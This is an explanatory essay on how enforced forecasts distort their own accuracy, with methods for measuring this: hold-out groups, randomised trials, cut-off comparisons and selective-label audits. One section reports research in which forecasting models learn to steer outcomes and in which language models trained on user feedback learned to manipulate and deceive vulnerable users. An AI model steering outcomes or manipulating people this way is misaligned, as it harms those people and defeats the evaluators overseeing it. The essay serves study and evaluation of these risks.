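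Boeken and colleagues propose removing the reward for predictability by estimating how unpredictable the event was and subtracting that from the squared error. If a forecaster announces 100% for 100 similar cases and the event happens in 90, the corrected error is about 0.009. If the forecaster announces 50% and the event happens in 50, the corrected error is about −0.003, so the accurate forecast now scores better. The correction needs at least two outcomes for each kind of case, and many more for a precise estimate. It would also be useless under full enforcement, because every forecast that staff can meet would come true.

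### Training methods that hide or reveal the incentive

A model does not necessarily learn to steer just because steering would improve its score. If a developer repeatedly retrains a model on the latest outcomes in the 0.1 + 0.8p example, its forecasts approach the honest value of 0.5, much as the retrained nursing-home forecast moved toward 20 days. Each round fits outcomes that have already happened, so retraining never accounts for the effect of the new forecast. But if the developer deploys one model that announces 0.5 and another that announces 1, the second steers the outcome and has the lower error, so keeping the model with the lower error selects for steering.

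In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this difference. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and training. In one of their tests, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes its expected error at that step. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step. The model can therefore reduce its later error by making a larger error now.

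Models trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its current error, passed the test by predicting close to zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the models often failed, even though the measure of error was the same.

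Avoiding population-based training is not a complete safeguard. In another test, Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, was set up to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should have ignored a choice that paid off one step later. In three of five runs, it made that choice 80% to 90% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues largely prevented steering in these tests by moving models between copies of the environment, so that the next model to arrive got the benefit of the previous one's steering. A company could similarly rotate versions of a tool between nursing homes. But the method did not work in their simulation of a news service, where models were judged by how accurately they predicted users' clicks. Population-based training raised accuracy faster there, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations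 changed users, it shows that a training method can increase such changes, but not how large they are on real services.

A developer could run a similar test by applying the full training process to simulated events that follow the 0.1 + 0.8p rule. Forecasts that settle near 0.5 would suggest that the process hides the incentive to steer, while forecasts near 0 or 1 would suggest that the process reveals it. The test should include any step where people compare deployed versions and keep the most accurate, since that step can select for steering even if training does not. A process that passes could still be unsafe in a more complicated setting, where there may be other ways to influence outcomes.

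### Scoring only forecasts that nobody saw

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose removing the incentive to steer outcomes. An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions, and they worried that a powerful one might use its answers to manipulate people. Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only in randomly chosen cases where its answer stays hidden and an automatic system checks it against what happens. When people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever the outcome. A forecast can't influence an event if nobody sees it, so an ordinary proper scoring rule once again rewards honest forecasts.

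Institutions can apply the same idea by hiding the forecasts for a hold-out group from staff. If the nursing home trained its model only on patients in that group, the model could learn to forecast 20 days for the woman with the broken hip, no matter how strictly the manager enforced the forecasts that staff did see.

The method has several costs:

- **It learns slowly.** If the home hides 2% of its forecasts, only one patient in 50 provides training data.
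- **It does not predict what will happen after publication.** Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company that would earn 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 if the network publicly forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.
- **No other forecast can replace the hidden one.** If staff ask a second model the same question and read its answer, the outcome is no longer free of a forecast's influence.
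- **The event must still be able to happen.** A model can't learn whether a treatment works from hidden cases unless some of those patients receive it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests an easier alternative, which is to ask the model for the probability of an event assuming that its answer has no influence. But if that assumption contradicts the model's training data, any answer could appear valid. This might happen at a home whose records all come from patients with enforced forecasts, because the training data would include no stays without one.

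Developers could also keep deployment results out of the choice of model. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training on a fixed data set and never rewarding or selecting a model for the effects of its deployed predictions. Developers may add later outcomes to a future model's training data, but may not use them to choose between versions of the current model. This would stop the company with the two nursing-home tools from choosing the reminders because of their lower error. It would not repair the company's data, because a future model would still learn from stays that earlier forecasts had shortened. Bengio and colleagues' argument is theoretical and hasn't been tested on a trained system in the paper.

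### Making forecasters compete

Institutions often need a forecast for each action they might take. Suppose a nursing home asks which of two therapies is more likely to get a patient walking. Therapy A works half the time and therapy B a quarter of the time. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the home chooses A, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A works only 20% of the time, the home chooses B, and the error falls to about 0.19. The patient gets the worse therapy, and the home can't discover the lie because it never tries A.

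In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) proposes asking two or more forecasters and scoring each on how much more accurate it is than the others. With two forecasters, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. Choosing an outcome that is easier to predict helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage by doing so.

In the therapy example, suppose the home believes the more favourable forecast for each therapy. If one forecaster claims 20% for A and the other honestly reports 50%, the home chooses A. The liar's expected error is 0.34 and its rival's is 0.25, so the liar loses by 0.09. If both lie about A, either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that under this rule, whenever no forecaster could gain by changing its report, the decision-maker chooses the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest, though those for rejected actions need not be.

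The proof assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. If the rival instead knows nothing and always announces 50%, its squared error is 0.25 whatever happens. Subtracting that constant does not cancel the benefit of a more predictable outcome, so the incentive to steer returns. Running two copies of one model avoids the difference in information. Hudson has tested the method only in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained there without competition became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and their advice stopped improving earlier. Competition prevented this and also reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

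### Evidence from language models

The evidence that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy will steer outcomes comes from proofs and small simulations. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to show that rewarding a language model for accuracy teaches it to steer real events.

Training methods that could produce steering are already in use. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes rewarding models for low squared error on actual outcomes, and reports improvements of 5% to 10%. Steering cannot earn a reward if the events are already over. But if a developer publishes the forecasts and rewards the model once the outcomes are known, the reward includes any effect the forecasts had on those outcomes. In the 0.1 + 0.8p example, this would favour announcements near 0 or 1. Hudson notes that even a model trained only on past events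 could start to steer once it is deployed where its forecasts can affect outcomes.

Models trained on outcomes can drift toward forecasts of 0% or 100% after long training. The 2025 paper treats this drift as a likely sign that the model is not searching and reasoning properly, which is a simpler explanation for the pattern than steering.

People respond to forecasts they think come from AI. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), some participants gave up a guaranteed reward because of a prediction about their choice that they thought came from AI. The effect was still detectable after they had repeatedly seen the predictions fail. No algorithm was making the predictions, so the experiments show that people can be steered this way, but not that a model would learn to do it.

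The closest test of what a language model would learn rewarded models for positive user feedback rather than forecast accuracy. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models with simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with the rest. If a forecasting model learned to steer as selectively, average results would hardly show it, so an evaluator would need to check results separately for the people or staff who follow forecasts most readily.

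## Running experiments that reveal the outcome without the forecast

An institution that controls who sees a forecast can run experiments as well as study its own records. It can hide or change the forecast in some cases and observe what happens.

An experiment of this kind can show both whether the forecast was right and whether using it helped anyone. The evaluator checks whether it was right by comparing hidden forecasts with what happened in the same cases. To see whether it helped, the evaluator compares patients whose forecasts staff saw with patients whose forecasts staff did not see, using an outcome that matters to the patients, such as whether they could walk when they went home. The two results can differ because a correct forecast helps nobody if staff ignore it or have nothing useful to offer, while a wrong one might still do some good if it makes staff plan ahead.

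### Silent running before launch

The simplest design is to test the model before anyone uses it. For a few months, the model makes a forecast for every new patient, and the home stores the forecasts out of sight of anyone who could act on them. If they miss by an average of five days, that is the model's real error, because nobody was enforcing them.

Silent running adds little burden beyond delay, but it assumes that later patients will resemble those in the test and that no other forecast is already influencing care. If the home is still enforcing quotas set by an older model, the new model scores better in the silent test if it predicts those quotas.

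The test also has to last long enough for the outcomes to happen. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (2026) describes a model in Amsterdam that scores each day's cardiology outpatients without guiding their care. It predicts unplanned hospital admission or death within two years, so fully checking one day's scores takes two years. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (2026) describes a four-month silent test of a model that predicts opioid overdoses over the next three months. Only patients scored in the first month of such a test can be followed for the full three months before it ends.

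A silent test ends on launch day and can't show how staff will respond to the forecast, but the home should keep the result as a baseline. If the average error falls from five days to half a day in the month of the launch, and nobody has changed the model, staff have probably started moving patients to match the forecast.

### A hold-out group

A hold-out group continues the silent test for some patients after launch. A computer picks these patients at random, and the home computes and stores their forecasts but hides them from everyone who could act on them. Managers shouldn't pick the patients, because they might choose those who seem unusual or difficult.

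Suppose forecasts miss by an average of five days in the hold-out group and by half a day elsewhere. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, so the model's own error, without enforcement, is about five days in both. Outside the hold-out group, staff have therefore removed 4.5 of the five days by enforcing the forecasts, and the enforcement strength λ is 4.5/5 = 0.9.

The evaluator should look at individual errors as well as averages. Suppose the forecast is 15 days for three patients who need 12, 20 and 30 days, and the insurer can only cut stays short. The average error would be 7.7 days in the hold-out group and one day elsewhere. The insurer would close the whole gap for the two patients who would have overrun and none of it for the patient who needs 12 days, but an evaluator who saw only the averages could conclude that λ is 0.87 for everyone.

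The home also has to hide everything that depends on the forecast. If a coordinator schedules the first coverage review for the forecast date, the forecast can still affect when the patient leaves. Weekly reviews for every patient whose forecast is hidden would avoid this. The home should also leave these patients out of any staff target, or staff will have a reason to hurry their discharge too.

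#### How many patients it takes

Two groups of patients will differ a little by chance. Suppose the home wants to detect a three-day difference in average stay, and lengths of stay have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around the average) of 10 days. For two equal groups, the number of patients needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10²/3² ≈ 174

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a three-day difference if there is one. Allowing for a few unusable records, the home needs about 180 patients per group. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many.

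The groups need not be the same size. If the home hides one forecast in ten, about 97 patients with hidden forecasts and 870 others give the same statistical power. A home with 400 admissions a year would need almost two and a half years to admit that many patients, but a chain of 20 such homes could do it in about six weeks.

Testing whether the forecast helps or harms patients usually requires more patients. To detect a rise from 12% to 18% in the share who return to hospital, the home would need about 550 patients per group.

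#### When staff carry forecasts into hidden cases

The most likely failure is *contamination*, in which the forecasts staff see for some patients affect how they treat patients whose forecasts are hidden. A nurse who has seen "15 days" for dozens of patients with broken hips will plan for about 15 days even when the next such patient's forecast is hidden.

Suppose this habit closes half the gap for patients whose forecasts are hidden. The woman with the broken hip, who needs 20 days, stays 17.5. The hold-out error for patients like her is 2.5 days, so the model looks twice as accurate as it is. If the error is half a day for patients whose forecasts staff can see, the evaluator will also calculate λ as 0.8 when it is 0.9.

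Contamination should be weakest just after launch, so the home should begin the hold-out on the first day and compare its early results with the silent test. If the stays of patients whose forecasts are hidden drift toward those forecasts over the months, habit is one likely cause. Hiding forecasts for whole homes rather than individual patients keeps the staff in those homes from learning the pattern, but it takes more patients because stays within the same home tend to be similar.

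### Two clinical trials with hidden scores

Walker, French and colleagues (2023) separated the two questions in *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*. Their model predicted which patients at a children's hospital in Nashville would develop a dangerous blood clot. It scored every child daily, and the hospital's software randomly assigned each admission to one of two groups. In the intervention group, a blood specialist reviewed children with a predicted risk of at least 2.5% and advised their doctors on whether to give preventive drugs. In the control group, the doctors received no such advice.

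The researchers measured accuracy only in the control group, because the advice might have prevented clots in the intervention group. The AUC was 0.80, so the model ranked children's risk well. But using it didn't measurably help them: clots developed in 58 of 8,710 control admissions (0.7%) and 77 of 8,717 intervention admissions (0.9%), a difference that could be due to chance.

The model led to treatment for few children. Of the 974 high-risk admissions in the intervention group, the specialists reviewed 490, because they didn't work on weekends or holidays. They recommended drugs for 287, and doctors started the drugs for 74. So the trial is good evidence that using the model this way didn't reduce clots, but weak evidence about whether giving the drugs to more children would have reduced them.

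The trial also shows why evaluators should compare the randomly assigned groups. Among the children for whom specialists recommended drugs, 9.5% of those who received them developed clots, compared with 4.2% of those who did not. The drugs may look harmful here only because doctors accepted the advice for the sickest children. After Walker and colleagues adjusted for predicted risk, they found no difference.

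The same kind of comparison can make a model look more useful than it is. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports a nonrandomized trial in which 2,906 hospital admissions triggered an alert. Cardiac arrest followed in 1.06% of cases where staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours, and in 2.07% of the rest. But a patient whose heart stopped before anyone arrived could have been counted in the second group, which would make responding to alerts look more effective than it was.

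#### Choosing who gets the ambulance

A more recent trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), measured how far staff followed a risk score at two Swedish ambulance dispatch centres between 2021 and 2024. When an ambulance became free and several low-priority patients were waiting, the dispatcher pressed a button to compare them. The software then randomly either marked the patient with the highest risk score or stored the scores without showing them.

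The analysis covered 1,245 of these decisions. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the highest-scoring patient 80.9% of the time when they could see the mark and 54.0% of the time when they couldn't. Showing the mark therefore changed the choice in at least a quarter of cases.

To judge whether the choices were better, Spangler and colleagues used a standard severity score based on vital signs such as pulse and temperature. Ambulance crews usually took these measurements on arrival, without knowing whether the dispatcher had seen the model's score. Vital signs don't depend on anyone's opinion of the forecast, which made them a better test than the outcomes used to train the model. Those outcomes included the crew's own decision about whether to drive to hospital with lights and sirens.

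The first ambulance went to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time with the score and 62.5% without it. Random choice would have achieved 55.7%, partly because ties counted as correct. If dispatchers had always followed the model, the figure would have been 72.2%. The improvement was barely statistically significant, and the researchers warn that redoing the random step they used to fill in missing data could change whether it is significant. They had planned for 1,500 decisions but stopped early so that one of them could include the trial in a doctoral thesis. The trial did not measure whether using the score improved patients' recovery.

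The researchers checked for contamination by testing whether dispatchers without the score got better over time, as they might if they were learning from the model, and found no improvement. However, dispatchers may have repeated the comparison when the software hid the score. The researchers had expected this and programmed the software to give the same result for the same patients, but adding another patient produced a new random draw. They excluded 350 comparisons because no ambulance left before the next one, and the score was hidden in 200 of these, more than chance would explain. Anyone running a hold-out should record every request for a forecast, including repeated ones.

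### Shifting the target at random

A home can also change some forecasts at random instead of hiding them, so that it doesn't have to wait for similar patients to get different forecasts by chance. If adding two days to the targets staff see lengthens stays by an average of 1.8 days, λ is again 0.9.

This design is very good at showing that a target influences staff. If forecasts really miss by about five days on average, the standard deviation of the errors will typically be about six days. At λ = 0.9, staff reduce that to 0.6 days, so a 1.8-day shift is easy to detect even with a few patients.

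It is much worse at revealing how long patients needed to stay. With 180 patients per group, the plausible range for λ would be about 0.84 to 0.96. The woman with the broken hip had a 15-day forecast and a recorded stay of 15.5 days, so that range implies she needed between 18 and 27 days. A hold-out group of 180 would give the average difference between need and forecast to within about a day.

If payment can only cut stays short, the result means something different. Suppose three patients need 12, 20 and 30 days. Raising the target from 15 to 17 days lengthens the last two stays by two days each, so the average stay across all three patients rises by 1.33 days. Dividing by the two-day increase in the target gives 0.67, which is the share of patients whose departure date is fully determined by the target, not the share of each gap that the insurer closes.

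In care, an experiment should only lengthen target stays. A patient whose target moves from 15 days to 17 can still leave on day 15 if he is ready. But if a target moves from 15 days to 13, a patient may go home before she can reach the bathroom safely, and a fall there could break her other hip. Longer stays for 180 patients would, however, add about 324 days of care, and each extra day carries some risk of infection and may keep someone else waiting for a bed. Because the test only lengthens targets, it also can't show how staff would respond to shorter ones, which they might resist more.

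#### Measuring performative power

Researchers have used the same idea to measure the influence of online platforms. *Performative power* is the most that a platform could change people's outcomes, on average, by acting differently. For a set of possible actions *a*, it is

P = the largest value, over all *a*, of the average of |z(now) − z(a)|

where z(now) is a person's outcome under the platform's current conduct and z(a) is the outcome if it did *a* instead. If the nursing home could move each target by up to two days, and λ is 0.9 in both directions, its performative power over length of stay is 1.8 days per patient. The measure doesn't depend on whether the forecasts are accurate.

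Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power for search engines, whose rankings are much like forecasts of what a person will want to click. Their browser extension randomly rearranged some of the results each time a participant searched. Between September 2023 and January 2024, they recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, almost all on Google.

In Google's own order, the top result got 43% of clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and by 27 percentage points, to about 16%, when the extension swapped it with the third. The researchers tried only small changes, so Google could shift clicks by at least this much.

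Whichever order people saw, the top result got the most clicks. Click records would therefore have seemed to confirm any of the rankings, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe the rankings as close to performatively stable. But the experiment showed that Google's order did contain information, because Google's first result got more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when the extension moved them there.

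The method assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect how someone behaves in later searches. To make this plausible, the researchers kept the changes small enough that test users didn't seem to notice them. The extension took about 40 milliseconds to rearrange a page before showing it, and a repeated search produced the same arrangement. The researchers also discarded data from each person's first four days, when people might have been conscious of taking part in an experiment. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of a European Commission antitrust case against Google, had to stop after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse.

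The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical. However, the Commission had found a similar effect in British data when a result dropped two places. The experiment needed no help from Google, so the approach is useful to an outside evaluator who can alter what users see but can't change the model.

Existing data can sometimes provide a minimum as well. *Performative Power* (2022) used an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of about 21% over the second slot's average.

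### Introducing the forecast at different times

If a chain of homes wants every home to have the forecast eventually, it can still learn from the launch by starting homes on different dates, in random order, and comparing those that have started with those still waiting. Researchers call this a *stepped-wedge* trial when the schedule is planned and every home eventually starts.

Suppose the average stay in one home falls from 20 days to 19 after it starts using the forecast. Over the same months, a bad flu season raises the average from 21 days to 23 in a home that is still waiting to start. A before-and-after comparison of the first home would suggest that the forecast shortened stays by one day. But if stays there would otherwise have risen by two days, as they did in the waiting home, the estimated effect is a reduction of three days.

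This comparison measures the effect of everything that came with the launch, including training and any quota. It doesn't show whether the forecasts were right unless the waiting homes also run the model without showing staff its forecasts. It assumes that the homes would otherwise have followed similar trends and that the waiting homes haven't changed their practice in preparation. It is only possible until the last home starts, because after that there are no waiting homes to compare against.

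The number of homes matters as well as the number of patients. If differences between homes account for 5% of the variation in stays, and each home contributes 50 patients, a simple comparison of homes with and without the forecast would need about 600 patients per group instead of 174, or 12 homes in each group. Following the same homes before and after they start using the forecast can reduce the number needed.

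*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a South Korean trial that used this design in only four hospitals to test a model that predicts cardiac arrest. All four had switched to the model by the end of March 2026, and the researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027. With so few hospitals, an unrelated change at one of them, such as a new emergency team, could noticeably affect the result.

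### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off: Wisconsin's dropout warnings

An institution that launched a model without an experiment may still be able to compare people on either side of a cut-off. Wisconsin's education department has a Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, that estimates the chance that pupils in grades 5 to 8 will graduate from high school on time. The department uses cut-offs to label the pupils, and schools use the results to decide whom to help first.

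Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined about 215,000 pupils whose outcomes were known. The AUC was 0.80, and the labels separated pupils clearly:

| Risk label | Graduated on time |
|---|---|
| Low | 97% |
| Moderate | 83% |
| High | Under 70% |

The predicted probabilities of graduation were far too low. White pupils with a predicted chance of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Effective help would produce errors in this direction, but an error of 45 percentage points is much larger than any effect of the labels that the researchers found.

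To estimate that effect, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the system's cutoff for a high-risk label. The system adds a margin of about 0.03 to a pupil's predicted chance of graduating and labels the pupil high-risk if the total is below 0.785. They compared 1,888 pupils whose totals were within 0.01 of that cutoff and assumed that only the label could cause a jump in graduation rates there.

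The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate label. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power would take about 7,700 pupils that close to the cut-off, four times as many as the study had. This design costs little money because the institution has already made the decisions, but it usually has low statistical power because few cases lie near the cut-off.

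The warning system therefore ranked pupils well, but its benefit to them remained uncertain. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance or money to act effectively on the warnings. Earlier experiments, which randomly assigned whole schools to adopt warning systems, also found little effect. In one with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change.

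Better predictions might not have helped much either. The researchers trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. Among the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, 61% graduated with the first model and 68% with the second. Help that raised each of these pupils' chances of graduating by five percentage points would produce about 220 extra graduates per 40,000 pupils with either model. This assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which the study couldn't test. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts would also be easier to act on. However, targeting whole schools would miss struggling pupils in successful ones.

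### The objection to withholding forecasts

Hiding a forecast can seem unethical. If a model can detect that a patient is in danger, a hospital that withholds the warning from her doctor appears to be risking her life for research. She may not know about the experiment.

The main reply to concerns about withholding the forecast for some patients is that nobody knows before the experiment whether it helps. Patients in a hold-out group still get the care they would have received if the hospital had never bought the model. In the Nashville trial, the group whose doctors got advice had slightly more clots. If staff are enforcing a bad forecast, patients whose forecasts are hidden may be better off, since nobody sends them home early to meet a quota.

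This reply weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates. A hospital should therefore decide in advance what result would end the experiment, have an independent group check for harm, and let staff act on any danger they notice. It can also start where mistakes are least dangerous, as the Swedish study did by including only low-priority patients.

Consent is harder because asking every patient is often impractical. The Nashville hospital's ethics reviewers waived consent for that reason and because they judged the risk minimal. In Sweden, the researchers wrote to patients afterwards and let them withdraw, and 17% of otherwise eligible decisions included a patient who did. Not everyone considers such an experiment harmless, so an institution should at least announce it publicly and let people opt out.

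Shifting targets also risks deceiving staff, who act on a number that the model didn't produce. To avoid this, the home can tell them beforehand that it will lengthen some targets at random, without saying which, and that any patient who is ready may leave. Some staff may then trust every target a little less, which would lower the measured λ.

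## Estimating accuracy when no experiment is possible

Outside auditors, courts and regulators usually arrive after the institution has made its decisions. By then it is too late to test the forecast by hiding it from staff, so these reviewers have to rely on records. They can still use the records to narrow down how accurate the forecast was, but they first have to work out which outcomes are missing and why.

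### Outcomes that a decision prevented

Bail is the standard example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and a model forecasts whether he would miss his court date if released. The court learns whether the forecast was right only if the judge releases him. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, call such data *selectively labelled*, because outcomes exist only where an earlier decision allowed them to occur. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem when they compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's.

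Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 700, of whom 105 miss court. An auditor can score the model on those 700 but not on the other 300, whom the judge thought riskiest. If the judge had released all 1,000, the share missing court could have been anywhere from 10.5% (if all 300 had turned up) to 40.5% (if none had), and the auditor can't narrow that range from the records.

The auditor can't simply assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files, because judges see things that the files leave out. Two men may have identical records, but the judge releases only the one whose mother came to court and promised to drive him to trial. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker had such private information. To get a single answer, it assumes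 that, among people with the same records, the missing outcomes follow the same pattern as the known ones, and that everyone had some chance of release.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem is common wherever an institution screens people in or out. For example, a lender sees whether people repay only for the applicants it accepted.

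Retraining on such records can make a model much worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give a small example that applies to a lender whose applicants would all repay. Nine in ten applicants are of a common kind, and the rest are of a rare kind. The model has one setting, which controls how strongly it favours the rare kind, and the best value is zero. At any higher value, the lender accepts only the rare kind. The records then contain only rare applicants who repaid, so retraining pushes the setting to its maximum. This happens even if the model does not affect anyone's behaviour.

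Their remedy is to keep the rejected applicants in the data, set limits on how likely each was to repay, and train the model for the worst case within those limits. The distance between this model and the one that complete data would produce is bounded, and the bound is tighter if the lender rejects fewer people or can justify narrower limits. In a simulated lending market, the method did almost as well as retraining with every outcome known.

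### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Some judges release far more people than others. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, the lenient judges' records contain outcomes for the kind of defendant strict judges would have detained.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges in a method they call *contraction*. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient one releases 900 and the strict one 700. The auditor has the model rank the lenient judge's 900 by risk and pretends to detain the riskiest 200. That leaves 700, the same number the strict judge released, and the auditor knows what all of them did after release.

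| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Model, choosing from the lenient judge's 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 700 | 700 |
| Missed court | 180 | 105 | 80 |

With the same number of releases, the model's choices lead to 25 fewer missed court dates than the strict judge's. But the comparison slightly favors the model, because the model chose only from people the lenient judge had released. That judge had already detained 100 others, perhaps for reasons missing from the model's data. The method also can't show what those 100 would have done if released.

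In the same figures, the lenient judge released 200 more defendants and had 75 more missed court dates, which suggests that 37.5% of the defendants on whom the judges differ missed court. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and instead treats the judge as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that affects who is released but is otherwise unrelated to whether they turn up.

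This works only if the assignment is random in practice. If the court sends violent cases to its most experienced judge, and she is also the strictest, the comparison reflects differences between the cases as well as between the judges. The judges must also affect the outcome only by releasing or detaining people. This may not hold with bail, because a judge who sets a higher amount gives the defendant a stronger reason to return to court.

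The 37.5% figure also requires *monotonicity*, meaning here that the lenient judge would release everyone whom the strict judge would. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, call this a strong restriction. Suppose it fails because the judge who is more lenient overall is stricter about drunk driving. She releases 300 people whom the strict judge would detain, and detains 100 drunk drivers whom he would release. If 95 of the 300 and 20 of the 100 would miss court when released, she still has 200 more releases and 75 more missed court dates than he does. The estimate is therefore still 37.5%, although the true rates are about 32% for the first group and 20% for the drunk drivers.

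Researchers can also use methods suited to selective labels to check whether staff improve on a forecast when they depart from it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

In a nursing home, the auditor could compare care coordinators. Suppose a rota assigns them patients with broken hips whose forecasts average 15 days. One coordinator's patients stay 15.5 days on average, while the patients of another, who often ignores the forecast, stay 18. If coordinators only move stays closer to the forecast, the average stay without it would be at least 18 days, so the forecasts are at least three days too short on average. The true gap could be larger, because the second coordinator may also enforce the forecast, but less strictly.

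The comparison fails if every coordinator enforces the same target equally, and agreement between staff can then be misleading. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes earlier work that filled in missing outcomes by assuming that any case several decision-makers consistently rejected would have turned out badly. If they were all following one forecast, their agreement provides no evidence beyond the forecast itself.

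### What appeals can prove

Patients who appeal a denial get a second decision, and lawyers often cite the results of appeals as a measure of accuracy. The complaint against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, the tool that forecasts nursing-home stays, alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that about 0.2% of patients appealed. Many people have repeated the reversal figure as a "90% error rate".

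This calculation assumes that both figures are accurate and that every appeal was decided correctly. Of 10,000 denials, patients appealed 20 and won 18, so the 90% describes only those 20 cases. Nobody reviewed the other 9,980. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unreviewed denial was right, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong.

National figures narrow the range only slightly. KFF, a health policy research organization, analyses the data that insurers send to the government. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. These figures cover every service that needs advance approval, not only nursing-home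 care. The table also includes traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which requires advance approval for far fewer services. The last year with comparable appeals data is 2022.

| Per 10,000 denials | UnitedHealth complaint | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20 | 1,150 | 640 |
| Reversed | 18 | 928 | 184 |
| Upheld | 2 | 222 | 456 |
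| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,850 | 9,360 |
| **Smallest possible share wrong** | **0.18%** | **9.3%** | **1.8%** |
| **Largest possible share wrong** | **99.98%** | **97.8%** | **95.4%** |

Appeals succeeded almost three times as often in Medicare Advantage as in traditional Medicare (80.7% against 28.7%). But the two programmes' ranges for the share of denials that are wrong overlap almost completely, so these figures can't show which programme's share is larger.

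An auditor can narrow the range by also assuming that people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Denials that nobody appealed should then be wrong less often than appealed ones, which lowers the largest possible share of wrong denials for Medicare Advantage from 97.8% to 80.7%. But that assumption is easy to doubt, because a confused, exhausted patient with no family nearby may have a strong case and never appeal.

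The lower limit isn't certain either. A successful appeal may mean that the insurer made a mistake or that the doctor's first request left out a document. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer decides the first appeal, and an independent body automatically reviews the case if the insurer upholds its denial. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that government inspectors have suggested this automatic review encourages insurers to check their denials more closely at the first appeal. If so, the reversal rate depends partly on whether an outside body reviews the insurer's decisions.

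In that August 2026 analysis, which has the latest figures, 67% of appeals against standard (non-urgent) denials by the largest Medicare Advantage insurers succeeded in 2025. An auditor can't calculate a range from this number, because the new rules don't require insurers to publish how many denials people appealed. If people again appealed 11.5% of denials, between 7.7% and 96.2% of denials would have been wrong. The fall from 80.7% to 67% isn't good evidence of improvement, because the newer figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers.

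#### Sampling the denials that nobody appealed

A fairly small random sample of unappealed denials would add far more than any number of extra appeals. Suppose independent physicians review 400 of them and find that 30% were wrong. Sampling error puts the rate for all unappealed denials between about 25.5% and 34.5%. With the 2024 Medicare Advantage figures, the share of all denials that were wrong is then

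9.3% + (88.5% × 30%) ≈ 36%

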